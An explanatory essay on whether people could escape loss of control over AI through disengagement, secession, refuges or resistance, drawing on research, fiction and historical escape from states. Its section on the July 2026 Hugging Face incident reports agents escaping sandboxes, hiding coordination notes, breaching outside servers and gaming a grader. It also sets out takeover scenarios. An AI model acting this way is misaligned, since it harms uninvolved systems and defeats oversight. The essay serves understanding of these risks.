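# Whether people could defend themselves against loss of control over AI by withdrawing or seceding

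## What do loss of control, disengagement and secession mean?

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape what happens to them. Most research concerns prevention, but a smaller body of work, along with a good deal of fiction, considers what people could do if prevention failed. One old response to a power that nobody can govern is to get away from it by giving up its products, founding a community elsewhere, hiding, or fighting from somewhere it does not hold. Whether any of this would protect people depends on what sort of control they had lost and what the AI systems did next.

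### Degrees of control

Definitions of loss of control differ mostly in how hard the loss must be to reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence for governments, uses the term only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it.

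In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of loss of control, even in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where engineers use the phrase. They then plotted scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence, and distinguished three degrees. A deviation does some harm and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control does great damage, and containing it is possible but may cost a great deal. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. They left out gradual disempowerment because they judged it too uncertain to plot.

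*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control always belongs to somebody, at some level. People may have no say over what AI systems do and still control things they care about, such as growing and eating their food. They may also lose control of those things without any AI gaining it, if a malfunction wrecks the supply chain.

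Withdrawal rests on the idea that people can give up on steering AI and still keep control of their own lives. Chin and colleagues add a requirement that makes this look less likely to work. They call it requisite variety, which means having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. A village can have enough capacity to cope with a drought but far too little to resist a stronger neighbour that wants its river.

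### Slow loss

In slow loss, AI gradually takes over economic, political and cultural roles until human wishes no longer steer institutions, without anyone seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that this could happen. It starts with why institutions have served people, which is partly that people vote and choose what to buy, and partly that institutions could not run without them. Firms needed workers and had to pay them, and the workers spent their wages on things that people want. Governments needed taxes on those wages. They also needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders, and officials, who could delay carrying them out, so even a dictator had to keep many people willing to cooperate.

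AI can replace people as workers, taxpayers and police. A firm that automates a job stops paying the wage, so human spending determines a smaller share of what the economy produces. A government that draws its revenue from automated companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. The usual comparison is with states that live off oil, which political scientists call rentier states and which have tended to answer to their citizens less than states that live off taxes. Automated surveillance and policing need no recruits who might refuse orders. Elections can continue throughout, but citizens can no longer back their votes with effective strikes and mutinies. These losses also reinforce one another, since automated firms can pay for lobbying and AI-written media can shape what voters ask for. Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and a company or country that holds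 back falls behind those that do not.

Late in this process, a citizen still has a vote and a bank account, but software decides their benefits, their rent and how their street is policed, and no official knows how to run these services without it. The party that promised to put people back in charge wins the election, then finds that it cannot afford to keep its promise.

Kulveit and colleagues separate relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. David Duvenaud, a co-author, summed up the core of the argument to the podcast host Rob Wiblin: "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Wiblin objected that people will own the AI systems and collect the profits. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy had the land and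 the connections before the Industrial Revolution and still missed most of the new wealth. He also granted that humans might go on collecting a small rent forever, and called this one of the fuzzier parts of the story. It is fuzzier because relative disempowerment follows fairly directly from people no longer being needed, while absolute disempowerment also requires that owners lose their property or can no longer live off it.

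Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the people in such stories merely watch. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI, so Jedlička expects organised conflict long before the end of the process. But strikes work only while employers need the strikers, and the mechanism removes that need, so the objection holds better for the early years than for the late ones. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds instead of sliding together into one global condition, which means that people who hope to leave may have somewhere to go.

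### Limited rogue AI and the Hugging Face incident

Limited rogue AI means systems that act outside human control and do damage but do not dominate the world. A small real case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was running several models through ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The test machines had no direct internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

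Agents, which are running copies of a model that act on their own, got stuck on these tasks and found ways round the barriers. Most of the agents that mattered were copies of a single unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they left notes for one another in the directory names of a shared software store and exploited flaws in the store to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions. They ran code on dozens of its servers by using login credentials they found exposed online and exploiting more flaws that nobody had known about. The timeline in 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* puts the total at about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files.

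Some agents declined to take part. One agent paused over whether the attack was authorised, but went ahead after another posted the word GO. The effort did not improve the scores, because most agents already had the right flag and wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

The episode was much less serious than the larger situations, and nobody lost control of a power station or an army. The agents were trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut them out within days, and OpenAI (2026) deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. On the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed, the episode looks like a deviation. It does not meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the expense and delay of regaining control were ones a company could bear.

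Most of the agents stopped at once in the early hours of 12 July, and nobody knows why. Hugging Face locked out the rest a day later. Other agents then broke into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI discovered the whole affair only on 19 July, after an alarm, although one of its teams had noticed message-board activity in late May. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had described such behaviour as rudimentary and confined to particular laboratory settings.

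Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, thought the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", as quoted in the newsletter Platformer. The comparison was about how many agents there were, how well they cooperated, and how ambitious and deceptive they became. On this view, another jump of that size might lead agents to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That is a reasonable fear about AI companies, but it doesn't explain how such an operation would get the factories, fuel and machines it would need to rule people who had left the network.

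The agents' choice of target is more relevant to withdrawal. Hugging Face had no part in the test and was not in conflict with anyone, but the agents attacked it because they could reach it and it might hold something they could use.

In a worse case of the same kind, rogue systems might run on stolen computers in many countries while governments tried to shut them down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes how authorities would cut off what the systems run on, starting with parts of the network and ending, at the extreme, with the power supply. Dormant copies on scattered devices could restart the incident once the power came back. Ordinary people would need protection from the shutdowns as well as from the AI, so a community with its own food and generators would have a real advantage.

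### Indifferent AI and hostile AI

Indifferent AI holds power and pursues its own projects without trying to harm people, but it uses the land, energy and materials they need. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes such a case. Robots have taken over most of the work and make up most of the electorate. In one region after another, covering farmland with solar panels pays better than growing food on it. Food runs short, and pollution poisons humans but doesn't harm the machines. People protest, but they have nothing to bargain with. Some turn to violence, and the machines kill them as pests. Most of the others starve within a few years.

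Critch and Tsimerman wrote this scenario to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone. It isn't evidence that events would go this way, but it shows that a slow loss of control can lead to AI that is indifferent to people, without any visible break. It also shows that a system with no ill will towards people may still kill those who get in its way.

Hostile AI holds or seeks power and tries to subdue or eliminate people. For example, the hidden operation that Cotra described could grow until it can disable the companies and armed forces that might shut it down, then hunt for survivors because they might one day build a rival. This motive makes a large difference to people in a remote valley, because it gives hostile AI a reason to look for them, whereas indifferent AI may leave them alone until something in the valley becomes valuable.

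### Disengagement, secession, refuge and resistance

Disengagement means ceasing to use or depend on AI while remaining in the existing state and economy. A hospital that goes back to human radiologists is disengaging, and so is a family that stops using chatbots. Secession means forming a separate community with its own territory, government and economy. A refuge is a place that people prepare so that a small group can survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Resistance is organised action to disable AI systems or take power back from them.

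People often use arguments about one of these against another. The claim that no bunker could hide people from a superintelligent enemy is about refuges and hostile AI, and has no bearing on whether a town could run its schools and clinics without AI during a slow loss of control. A town that managed this for fifty years would have shown that its neighbours tolerated it, but not how it would fare under attack. Resistance can also undermine the other three. A community that sabotages data centres gives an indifferent AI a reason to notice it, and a refuge that sends out raiding parties will not stay hidden for long.

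Disengagement requires the least of people, but dependence on AI can make it impractical. An organisation may keep legal authority over an AI system and physical access to its off switch, yet have no other way to make payments or run hospital wards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the right to withdraw in such cases as only nominal. People can also lose the skills they need to work without AI. In one study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is a modest effect from a single study, though it appeared within a short time.

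A remedy that Gruetzemacher proposes faces the same difficulty. Gruetzemacher classes slow loss as an accident, and for accidents recommends circuit-breakers, which shut a system off automatically, like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. A circuit-breaker helps only if people can get by while the system is off. Fallback systems and staff who still practise without AI would make that possible, but somebody has to maintain them in advance.

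### What withdrawal would have to achieve

Secession and refuge avoid that dependence by starting again somewhere else, and they work as protection only under four conditions.

**The group must be either out of reach or not worth reaching.** Either condition is enough. Distance and concealment protect the group less as AI systems become more capable. Whether the group is worth reaching depends on what it holds and what the AI is trying to get. The second condition mostly can't be met against hostile AI, because the AI is trying to remove the group's ability to recover.

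**It must be able to feed, power and repair itself.** Economists call an economy that meets its own needs without trade an autarky. Repair is probably the hardest part, since a farm that grows plenty of wheat cannot make a bearing or a microchip. A refuge may get through a limited rogue AI emergency on stored goods, but a seceding community has to keep replacing everything that wears out indefinitely.

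**It must keep its land.** Legal title protects it only as far as some stronger party is willing to enforce that title. In the interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud imagined a small commune that has opted out of the economy and lives contentedly on one acre. The society around it doesn't hate the commune, but comes to regard this use of land and sunlight as "criminally decadent".

**The community's members must stay.** This condition is hardest to meet when control is lost slowly, which is also when leaving is physically easiest. Duvenaud expects a possibly long period in which almost every service gets better and cheaper, and a community that had given up AI would have to keep its children from leaving throughout that period.

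## What happens in fiction and scenarios to people who leave or defy the machines?

Since the 1870s, long before anyone researched withdrawal from machines, novelists have imagined people who smash machines before they grow too capable, climb out of cities that machines run, or found colonies beyond their reach. Some live in peace for centuries, and others undergo brain surgery. The outcome depends mostly on whether those who leave can manage without what they left behind, and on whether the machines have any reason to follow them.

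### Outsiders who outlast the machine

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), nearly everyone lives alone in an identical underground room. A worldwide system called the Machine supplies food, air, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. People believe nothing larger than a fern survives on the surface. The ruling committee punishes serious offenders with Homelessness, which means expulsion to the surface without a respirator. The bones of earlier rebels still lie around the exits.

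Kuno, a young man who wants to see the stars from the ground, mostly needs physical strength to get out. Officials kill babies who look likely to grow up strong, and adults hardly walk. He starts by pacing a railway platform, then exercises until he can hold a pillow at arm's length for several minutes. He climbs a forgotten ventilation shaft and comes out in a grassy hollow in Wessex, where the open air hurts so much that he can only lie beside the hole and breathe the artificial air leaking from it.

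The leak brings up the Mending Apparatus, a set of long white repair devices that look like worms. They close the gap and drag down everything loose in the hollow, including brushwood, ferns and Kuno. A woman who lives on the surface hears him shouting and comes to help, and one of the worms kills her by piercing her throat. Others like her hide in the mist and wait for the underground civilisation to end.

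This is close to what indifferent AI would do. The apparatus is mending a hole, and the woman dies because she is standing near it. Its work doesn't require it to search the hills for her neighbours. The people inside don't look either, since they find the surface dull and keep the air-ship blinds down. A few years later the authorities abolish respirators, so nobody can go and check.

Then the Machine breaks down. Each worker understands only one part of it, and when the Mending Apparatus fails, there is nothing to mend it with. People get used to groaning music and stinking bathwater, but not to losing their beds. Then communication, light and air fail. Everyone in the city dies, including Kuno and his mother. Before they die, Kuno is sure that the Homeless will carry on and never rebuild the Machine, while his mother expects some fool to start it again tomorrow.

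The Homeless survive because they never needed the Machine and because it could not keep itself going. The second reason would not apply to an AI that could repair its own power stations, and people hiding from it might wait for ever for it to stop. Kuno comes closer to describing such an AI in guessing that the Machine would let people die if it could work without them. Kulveit and colleagues made roughly the same argument more than a century later about institutions that stop needing workers.

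### Abolishing the machines first

In Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872), people act much earlier. A traveller crosses a mountain range and finds a country that destroyed most of its machinery about five hundred years before. The book that started the revolution concedes that no existing machine is dangerous, but warns that machines are improving fast while people hardly improve at all. It calls for destroying the advanced machines while that is still possible.

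The author describes a slow loss of control. People will slip into bondage so gradually that their interests and those of the machines never clash sharply enough to cause a fight, and most people will accept any arrangement that gives them better food and clothing for less money. Some of the author's contemporaries expect to do well out of it. They reason that the machines will look after people as farmers look after livestock, because machines will always need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. If the machines stopped needing people, this reason for looking after them would disappear.

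Butler's author also admits, more openly than most, how much harm withdrawal would do. He says that if every machine and all knowledge of machinery vanished, humanity would die out within six weeks. Even giving up steam power suddenly would be like doubling the population without growing any more food. He therefore asks only for the destruction of everything invented in the previous three hundred years. After a long dispute over whether washerwomen may keep a certain kind of mangle, the Erewhonians settle on 271 years.

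The civil war in Erewhon is said to have halved the population. The anti-machinists win by using every improvement in weapons and inventing several more, then burn the workshops and the engineering books and wipe out their opponents. Three centuries later, when nobody cares any more, antiquarians dig up the surviving fragments and work out what each one did. Erewhon therefore has scholars who understand the machines and museums full of them, and only a lack of interest stops anyone from switching them on.

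Erewhon is also a single country, and the rest of the world still has steamships. Back in England, the traveller tries to raise money for a company that would carry Erewhonians off to work on Queensland's sugar plantations. Butler meant this as satire on missionaries and colonists, but any country that gave up a powerful technology alone would have the same trouble with neighbours that kept it.

Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965) avoids that trouble by making abolition universal. More than ten thousand years before the story begins, a crusade called the Butlerian Jihad destroyed computers and thinking machines everywhere, and religion has since forbidden anyone to build a machine in the likeness of a human mind. In Herbert's original account, the enemy was partly human. People had handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of being free, which let other people who owned machines enslave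 them. The prequels by Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson describe the crusade as a war against the machines themselves.

The ban holds because people find substitutes. Specialists called Mentats train their minds to do the work of computers, and Navigators guide ships between the stars with the help of melange, a drug found on a single desert planet. The result is an empire where domination and dependence persist without thinking machines. Hereditary nobles rule, one guild controls space travel, and everybody depends on melange. The hero takes the throne by threatening to destroy the supply.

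Erewhon and Dune offer little guidance to people who have already lost control. The machines in Erewhon are steam engines that cannot fight back, and the crusade against machines in Dune ends before the novel begins. Erewhon does show that abolishing machines becomes more harmful as people come to depend on them for food. That is a reason to act early in a slow loss of control, when the danger is hardest to prove and the machines are most useful.

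### When the machines have a reason to follow

In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), small black robots called humanoids open an office in the town of Two Rivers. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They offer their services free to customers who sign over all their property.

Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier kind of robot, refuses to sign and makes no use of the humanoids, but this makes very little difference because everyone he depends on does use them. A customer wants her money back because she has seen a humanoid. One of his salesmen acquires one and stops working. His bank calls in his loans after meeting the new competitor. The firm that delivers his stock has already signed itself over, and before long humanoids staff the bank and assist the judge who handles his bankruptcy.

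He can't keep them out of the house either, because his wife has accepted the free trial. The humanoids rebuild it with doors that only they can open. They remove the kitchen knives, the sewing needles, the boy's football, and any novel about unhappy people in danger. The son runs away, but a humanoid recognises him on the road and brings him back. The daughter gives up the violin because she'll never play as well as her new teachers.

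The family's lodger, Sledge, has tried to escape on a larger scale. He invented the humanoids on a distant planet after a war that his own physics had made possible. He exempted himself from their control, so they could not touch him, interfere with him or enter his home unless he asked. In Williamson's story, Sledge says the exemption held until he tried to change the Prime Directive. The humanoids then overpowered him and put him on a ship, because their main purpose took priority over his freedom.

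Sledge has been moving from planet to planet for nearly fifty years. On several of them he published his discoveries so that people could build defences, but each time the humanoids arrived before they could. Under the Prime Directive, people who hold such dangerous knowledge need protecting more than anyone else, so preparing to resist gave the humanoids another reason to come.

In the garage flat, the two men build a weapon meant to destroy the humanoids' central computer from more than a hundred light-years away. It fails because the humanoids knew about it and had shielded the computer. They let Sledge finish the weapon because they wanted his new source of energy. They then operate on his brain. He wakes up cheerful, with no memory of having invented anything, and admires whoever invented the humanoids. On the drive home, Underhill assures his robot chauffeur that he is perfectly happy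 and won't need an operation.

The humanoids don't quite fit any of the four situations. They don't compete with people for resources and don't want to hurt anyone, but for a person who wants to leave, they are as bad as hostile AI. Indifferent AI may ignore a valley with few resources, but a machine that wants every human being to be safe cannot, and it would treat people living there without modern medicine as an urgent case. An AI whose purpose concerns people themselves, whether to protect them or kill them, therefore has a reason to reach any group that leaves.

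Sledge's exemption suggests how a promise of autonomy could fail. A powerful AI might sincerely agree to leave certain communities alone, but the agreement would last only while the AI ranked it above all its other goals. A community would learn whether it did only when the agreement conflicted with one of those goals.

Isaac Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict* (1950) has a gentler version of the same problem. In 2052, four computers called the Machines run the world economy, one for each region, but small problems have appeared, such as a surplus of steel and delays to a canal in Mexico. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, suspects that the Society for Humanity, a group of influential people who oppose the Machines, is ignoring their instructions to discredit them. He wants to outlaw the group.

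The robot psychologist Susan Calvin explains the minor losses differently. She says the Machines expect disobedience and allow for it in their calculations. They let the losses happen because each one makes an opponent lose a post or some influence. They do as little harm as they can, and the people affected blame bad luck. Byerley's police have nothing to do because the Machines have already dealt with the opposition.

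Byerley is appalled that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin replies that it never had one, because it had always been at the mercy of economic forces it did not understand. She adds that the Machines may know what sort of life suits people best. If that is farming or herding with a smaller population, they would steer people towards it without telling them. A village in Asimov's world that had gone back to the land could not tell whether it had escaped the Machines or was doing what they wanted.

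In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), a film by the Wachowskis, machines keep most of humanity in pods, drawing energy from their bodies while their minds live in a simulation. People who have got out live in Zion, an underground city that sends crews back to free others. Neo, whom many of them regard as a saviour, learns from the program that designed the simulation that Zion helps keep the system stable. Almost everyone accepts the simulated world so long as some part of the mind feels it had a choice. Zion takes in the small minority who refuse, who would eventually wreck the system if they stayed inside it.

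In the Matrix films, people who leave the machines' simulation go to Zion, a city with its own government, army and food. The machines still decide how long it survives. They have let it grow and destroyed it five times already, each time having the current saviour pick twenty-three people from the simulation to found it again. The city serves the machines by gathering the people most likely to cause trouble where they can do the least harm.

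The mechanism depends on the peculiar premise that the machines need working human bodies. An AI with no use for the people inside its system would have no reason to run an outlet for the discontented. But during a slow loss of control, a government might well have a reason to run one. People who leave for a commune stop voting, striking and complaining in the place they left, which could make that place easier to govern.

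### Winning a town, or starting a new country

In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), engineers and managers run an automated United States after a third world war. Most other people have lost their jobs to machines and can choose between the army and a public works corps. Paul Proteus, who manages the factory complex at Ilium, New York, first tries to withdraw by buying an old farm with no electricity, where he hopes to live by manual work. His wife likes the antique furnishings but does not intend to live there.

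He then becomes the figurehead of a revolt. It fails across most of the country but succeeds in Ilium, where crowds wreck nearly everything, including plants the leaders had wanted to keep because the town needs them for food and sanitation. With the authorities surrounding the town, the leaders walk through the ruins and find a delighted crowd watching a man mend a broken drinks machine. Other people are already hunting for parts to build more gadgets, and the leaders give themselves up.

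The people repairing the drinks machine had lost their jobs to automation, and nobody has told them to fix it. Vonnegut's point is that they enjoy this kind of work and are good at it. Automation had made their skill worthless, and the revolt made it valuable again by destroying the machines. This suggests that the urge to rebuild would be strongest right after a victory, well before a new generation had forgotten why anyone rebelled. A community without AI would therefore have to worry about its most capable members, who might stay and build AI again at home.

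The revolt in Ilium is against a government of human engineers. In Daniel H. Wilson's *Robopocalypse* (2011), a hostile AI called Archos turns cars, household robots and military machines on their owners. Cities are the most dangerous places because they have the most machines. Many refugees go to Gray Horse, an Osage Nation settlement in Oklahoma that has high ground, its own police force and people who are used to running their own affairs. The early machines work well on roads and in buildings but badly in rough country.

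Gray Horse survives the first attack and takes in outsiders, but it can't stay where it is, because Archos keeps designing machines that cope better with the terrain. Its people form an army, convert captured machines into vehicles and weapons, and march to the site in Alaska where Archos operates. Humanoid robots that have broken free of Archos and joined the human side deal the final blow.

Self-government gives Gray Horse time and a place to organise, but these would not have been enough without three pieces of luck: Archos is slow to learn about hills, it has a single headquarters within marching distance, and some of its own machines change sides. If any one of these had been missing, the town would have held out for a few years before Archos overran it. There is still some truth in the idea that a community with working institutions has an advantage when the surrounding state collapses,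 because it already has a chain of command.

In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), people secede without giving up machines. The story begins in a burger restaurant in North Carolina, where software called Manna tells the staff what to do, minute by minute, through headsets. It works so well that other employers adopt it, and then robots take the jobs. The unemployed go into cheap government housing, where they are fed, but robots turn them back if they wander too far.

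The narrator gets out because his father had bought him a share in the Australia Project. Its founder sold a billion shares at $1,000 each and used the trillion dollars to build a separate society in Australia. Robots do nearly all the work there too, but every resident owns an equal part of the system and receives an equal income from it.

The robots can make bearings and microchips, which solves the repair problem that would defeat most small communities. The arrangement also depends heavily on timing, because the shares went on sale while ordinary families could still find $1,000. The people in the housing blocks have no money left to buy their way out. If secession requires land and machinery, a group has to acquire them early in a slow loss of control, when few people yet see the need.

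Brain treats the Australian society as a happy ending, but he assumes that its network will go on serving everyone equally. Residents have spinal implants that connect them to the network, and the system can take control of a person's body to prevent a crime. If it stopped serving them, they could hardly resist a machine that controlled their limbs. They have escaped the people who owned the American robots, but they have escaped loss of control only if they can still correct or replace their own system, which Brain never tests.

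### Tegmark's divided world and his return to the farm

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible worlds after superintelligent AI arrives, and in two of them people live apart from it. These are sketches without characters or plots, and unlike most novelists, Tegmark gives reasons to doubt them.

In the first scenario, which Tegmark calls a libertarian utopia, the planet has three kinds of territory. Machine zones are vast factories and computing centres with no biological life. In mixed zones, robots live alongside humans, people with technological enhancements, and minds that run as software. Human-only zones ban machines with human-level intelligence or above. Life there resembles life today, with less poverty and better medicine, though the inhabitants know little about what happens elsewhere.

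The arrangement depends on private property. The machines are far richer than the humans, but they recognise human ownership. The human-only zones exist because their founders agreed early on never to sell land to a machine. In the mixed zones, where such sales are legal, land is the only thing people own that the machines want, and most landowners have sold some of it for a permanent income. People in the human-only zones have nothing to sell that the machines need, but this doesn't harm them, because they don't need to buy anything from the machines.

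Tegmark doubts that this would last, because it is hard to see why machines so much more powerful than people would keep respecting human property. In the scenario, they gain nothing by doing so. They might keep property rules among themselves to protect their own holdings, but those rules could leave humans out. The human zones are therefore safe only as long as the machines value property rights for everyone. Duvenaud's remark about a commune whose land use comes to look decadent suggests how they might stop valuing those rights.

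Tegmark's second scenario is a forced return to pre-industrial life, inspired by the Amish. A small group that controls a superintelligent AI decides to rid the world of advanced technology. The group runs a propaganda campaign in praise of simple farming, then releases an engineered disease that leaves about 100 million people alive, none of whom knows any science or engineering. Robots demolish the cities, factories and roads and teach the survivors to farm with early medieval tools. The robots then dismantle one another, and a nuclear explosion destroys the last of them along with the AI.

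On this account, humanity gains more than a thousand years without having to worry about AI. Tegmark thinks this could not last forever, because people would eventually either recover the technology or die out. A farming civilisation could not stop a large asteroid, and in about a billion years the warming Sun will boil away the oceans.

These two sets of doubts differ greatly in urgency. Someone choosing where to raise children can ignore the Sun, and a thousand years of safety would be a great success compared with any defence discussed so far. The scenario's problem is its beginning, because the simple life comes about only through an obedient superintelligence and the murder of most of humanity. People who had lost control of AI would have no obedient superintelligence. The weakness of the divided world, by contrast, could become fatal at any time if the machines reconsidered.

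### What stories are worth as evidence

A story can show that a mechanism is internally consistent. Williamson's *With Folded Hands* shows how even a kind machine could hunt down people who wanted to be left alone, and the reasoning doesn't depend on the robots or the invented physics. Vonnegut's drinks machine and the Wachowskis' safety valve are also useful, because anyone planning a separate community can ask whether it could fail in the same way.

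No story can show how likely its events are, because the author decides how strong each side is. Forster decided that the Machine could not maintain itself, and Wilson decided that Archos would have a headquarters. If they had chosen differently, the Homeless would still be hiding and Gray Horse would be a ruin. Named towns and a date also make a scenario feel more probable, even though each added detail makes it less likely, since one more thing has to come true.

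Stories also need living characters to follow, so novels about machine uprisings often feature bands of survivors in the hills. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this good-story bias in 2002 and warned that it distorts people's sense of which disasters are likely. By contrast, *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario intended as a forecast, covers the deaths of people hiding in bunkers in a single sentence.

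The machines in these stories usually have a weak point, because the hero needs a target to attack at the end. Forster's Machine relies on a power station in France, the humanoids have a central computer in a tower, and Archos can be found in Alaska. Software that can run on any sufficiently large group of computers need not depend on a single site, so destroying one might achieve very little.

Williamson's 1947 story leaves people no way to escape the humanoids. The magazine's editor, John W. Campbell, wanted a different ending for the novel that followed, and Williamson gave the people resisting the humanoids psychic powers. Kirkus Reviews found the novel, *The Humanoids*, more hopeful than the story. The added hope comes from powers that nobody has in real life, so it is no guide to anyone's chances against such machines.

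The bleak version is no more a forecast than the hopeful one. In *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), Williamson traced the story's emotional force to his childhood on an isolated ranch, where his anxious parents kept him in a crib for too long. That helps explain why the humanoids are convincing as smothering guardians, but it has nothing to do with how an AI would behave. Writers who set out to show how everyone could die, as Critch and Tsimerman did, are also biased. Averaging the hopeful and bleak stories would not cancel out the two biases, because nobody knows how large either one is.

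Fiction also distorts withdrawal in particular, because its machines are nearly always interested in people. They nurse them, farm them, study them or try to kill them, since a machine that ignored the characters would give them very little to do. Forster comes nearest to an exception, but even there the important scene is when the worms come up the shaft. Fiction is therefore least useful for thinking about indifferent AI, where a community's fate might depend on something as mundane as the price of its land or the route of a power line.

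## How did people who fled or shut out stronger powers fare?

People have left stronger powers, or kept them out, many times in history. These are real cases, so no author decided how strong each side was. Those powers were kingdoms, colonies and navies, so the comparison with AI is loose. But any power, including an AI, must be able to reach a place to take it, and needs a reason to try.

### Why kingdoms stayed out of the hills

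The political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott gave the best-known account of large-scale escape in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). The book is about the uplands from central Vietnam to north-eastern India, which some scholars call Zomia. They cover 2.5 million square kilometres and are home to about 100 million people from minority groups. Scott argued that over two thousand years, most of these people or their ancestors had fled the valleys to escape slavery, conscription, taxes, epidemics and war. The valley kingdoms, by contrast, saw them as leftovers from an earlier stage of civilisation.

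A valley kingdom depended on rice and the people who grew it, and both were hard to move or control over long distances. A porter carrying 36 kilograms could cover about 24 kilometres a day on flat, dry ground. An ox cart carried seven to ten times as much but needed a wide track and fodder for the oxen. Scott estimated that a kingdom's control became tenuous beyond about 300 kilometres, even on level ground with good roads. Control weakened much sooner in the hills, and Scott called this effect the friction of terrain. A British officer who crossed part of eastern Burma in 1892, with a hundred military police and a train of mules, averaged 13 kilometres a day in the dry season and reported that the rains would close the route.

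Hill farming made people even harder to tax. Valley rice grows above ground in permanent fields and ripens all at about the same time, so a tax collector can estimate the crop and an army can carry it off. Many hill farmers instead cleared a plot, used it for a while and moved on. Cassava, a root crop from the Americas, suited them especially well because they could plant it, leave, and come back to dig it up two years later. Guerrillas have liked it too, because soldiers can burn only the leaves.

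The hill people also lived in small, scattered groups, often with no chief whom a king could bribe, threaten or hold hostage. Defeating one hamlet did little to subdue the next. An army could still burn a village, but staying to govern the survivors cost more than they would ever pay in tax. The hill people relied throughout on brisk trade with the valleys, which was possible because the valleys wanted their forest products.

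Scott says his argument largely stops working after about 1945. All-weather roads, railways, aircraft, helicopters and telephones let governments reach the hills easily, and governments now wanted the copper, uranium, timber and dam sites there. They also moved lowland farmers uphill until they outnumbered the people already there. The change took time. After China's army entered Tibet in 1951, its advance force in Lhasa came close to starving. China sent 3,000 tons of rice by ship to Calcutta and then by mule over the mountains. It also used 26,000 camels to bring food from the north, and more than half of the camels died or were injured. China still kept Tibet, so being hard to reach protects a place only from powers unwilling to bear the expense.

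### What Scott's critics dispute

Historians of the region admired the book's boldness but doubted much of its evidence. The historian Victor Lieberman checked its notes and found that it cites only four of the more than 10,000 Burmese royal orders in a published collection. According to Understanding Society's *zomia reconsidered* (2010), his main objection is that the documents show rather little movement from the lowlands to the hills, except perhaps in central Vietnam. He also points to the highlands of Borneo, where people farmed shifting plots and spoke many local languages even though there was no predatory lowland kingdom to flee. If people live this way without a kingdom to flee, then a hill people's way of life is poor evidence that their ancestors fled one.

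Sadan (2010), who studied the Jinghpaw language of northern Burma for years, objects that Scott hardly defines "the state", although it changed enormously over the centuries he covers. Many upland people may have cared little about it for much of their history. The British colonial army recruited most eagerly among the groups living highest in the Kachin mountains, although Scott's argument implies that these groups would be the least involved with any government. Sadan also finds no sign that Jinghpaw speakers ever gave up writing, which Scott suggested some hill peoples did to stay hard to govern.

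These are serious objections to Scott's history of where hill people came from, but they matter less for withdrawal, because people whose ancestors had always lived in the hills could still have stayed free by being hard to rule. Two of Lieberman's smaller points matter more. In *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia* (2010), he notes that Burma's last dynasty obtained large rice levies from 700 kilometres away, more than twice Scott's limit. The Irrawaddy river connects the two regions, so distance alone did not protect people who lived near an easy route. He also notes that hill groups raided one another for slaves and kept many of the captives, so people beyond a king's reach could still end up under a stronger neighbour.

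### Palmares and the Jamaican Maroons

From the late sixteenth century, Africans enslaved on the sugar plantations of north-eastern Brazil escaped inland to the forested mountains of a region known as Palmares. Their villages grew into a federation that lasted about a century. Cultural Survival's *Quilombo* cites contemporary estimates of its population ranging from 11,000 to 30,000. A Dutch captain who led an expedition there in 1645 found one town abandoned and, three days' march further on, another with 220 houses, four smithies and a fence of pointed stakes. The people of Palmares traded with travelling merchants and raided plantations for cattle and captives. The captain reported that their king had anyone who ran away from Palmares hunted down and killed.

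The forest protected Palmares for a long time. History Today's *Zambi of Palmares is Beheaded* counts fourteen failed expeditions between 1672 and 1686. Portugal had more at stake than taxes, or it would surely have given up. The historian Luiz Felipe de Alencastro, in *Palmares*, explains that Portugal had lost much of its Asian trade to the Dutch and had come to depend on sugar grown by slaves in Brazil. It therefore attacked any community there that might side with a European rival.

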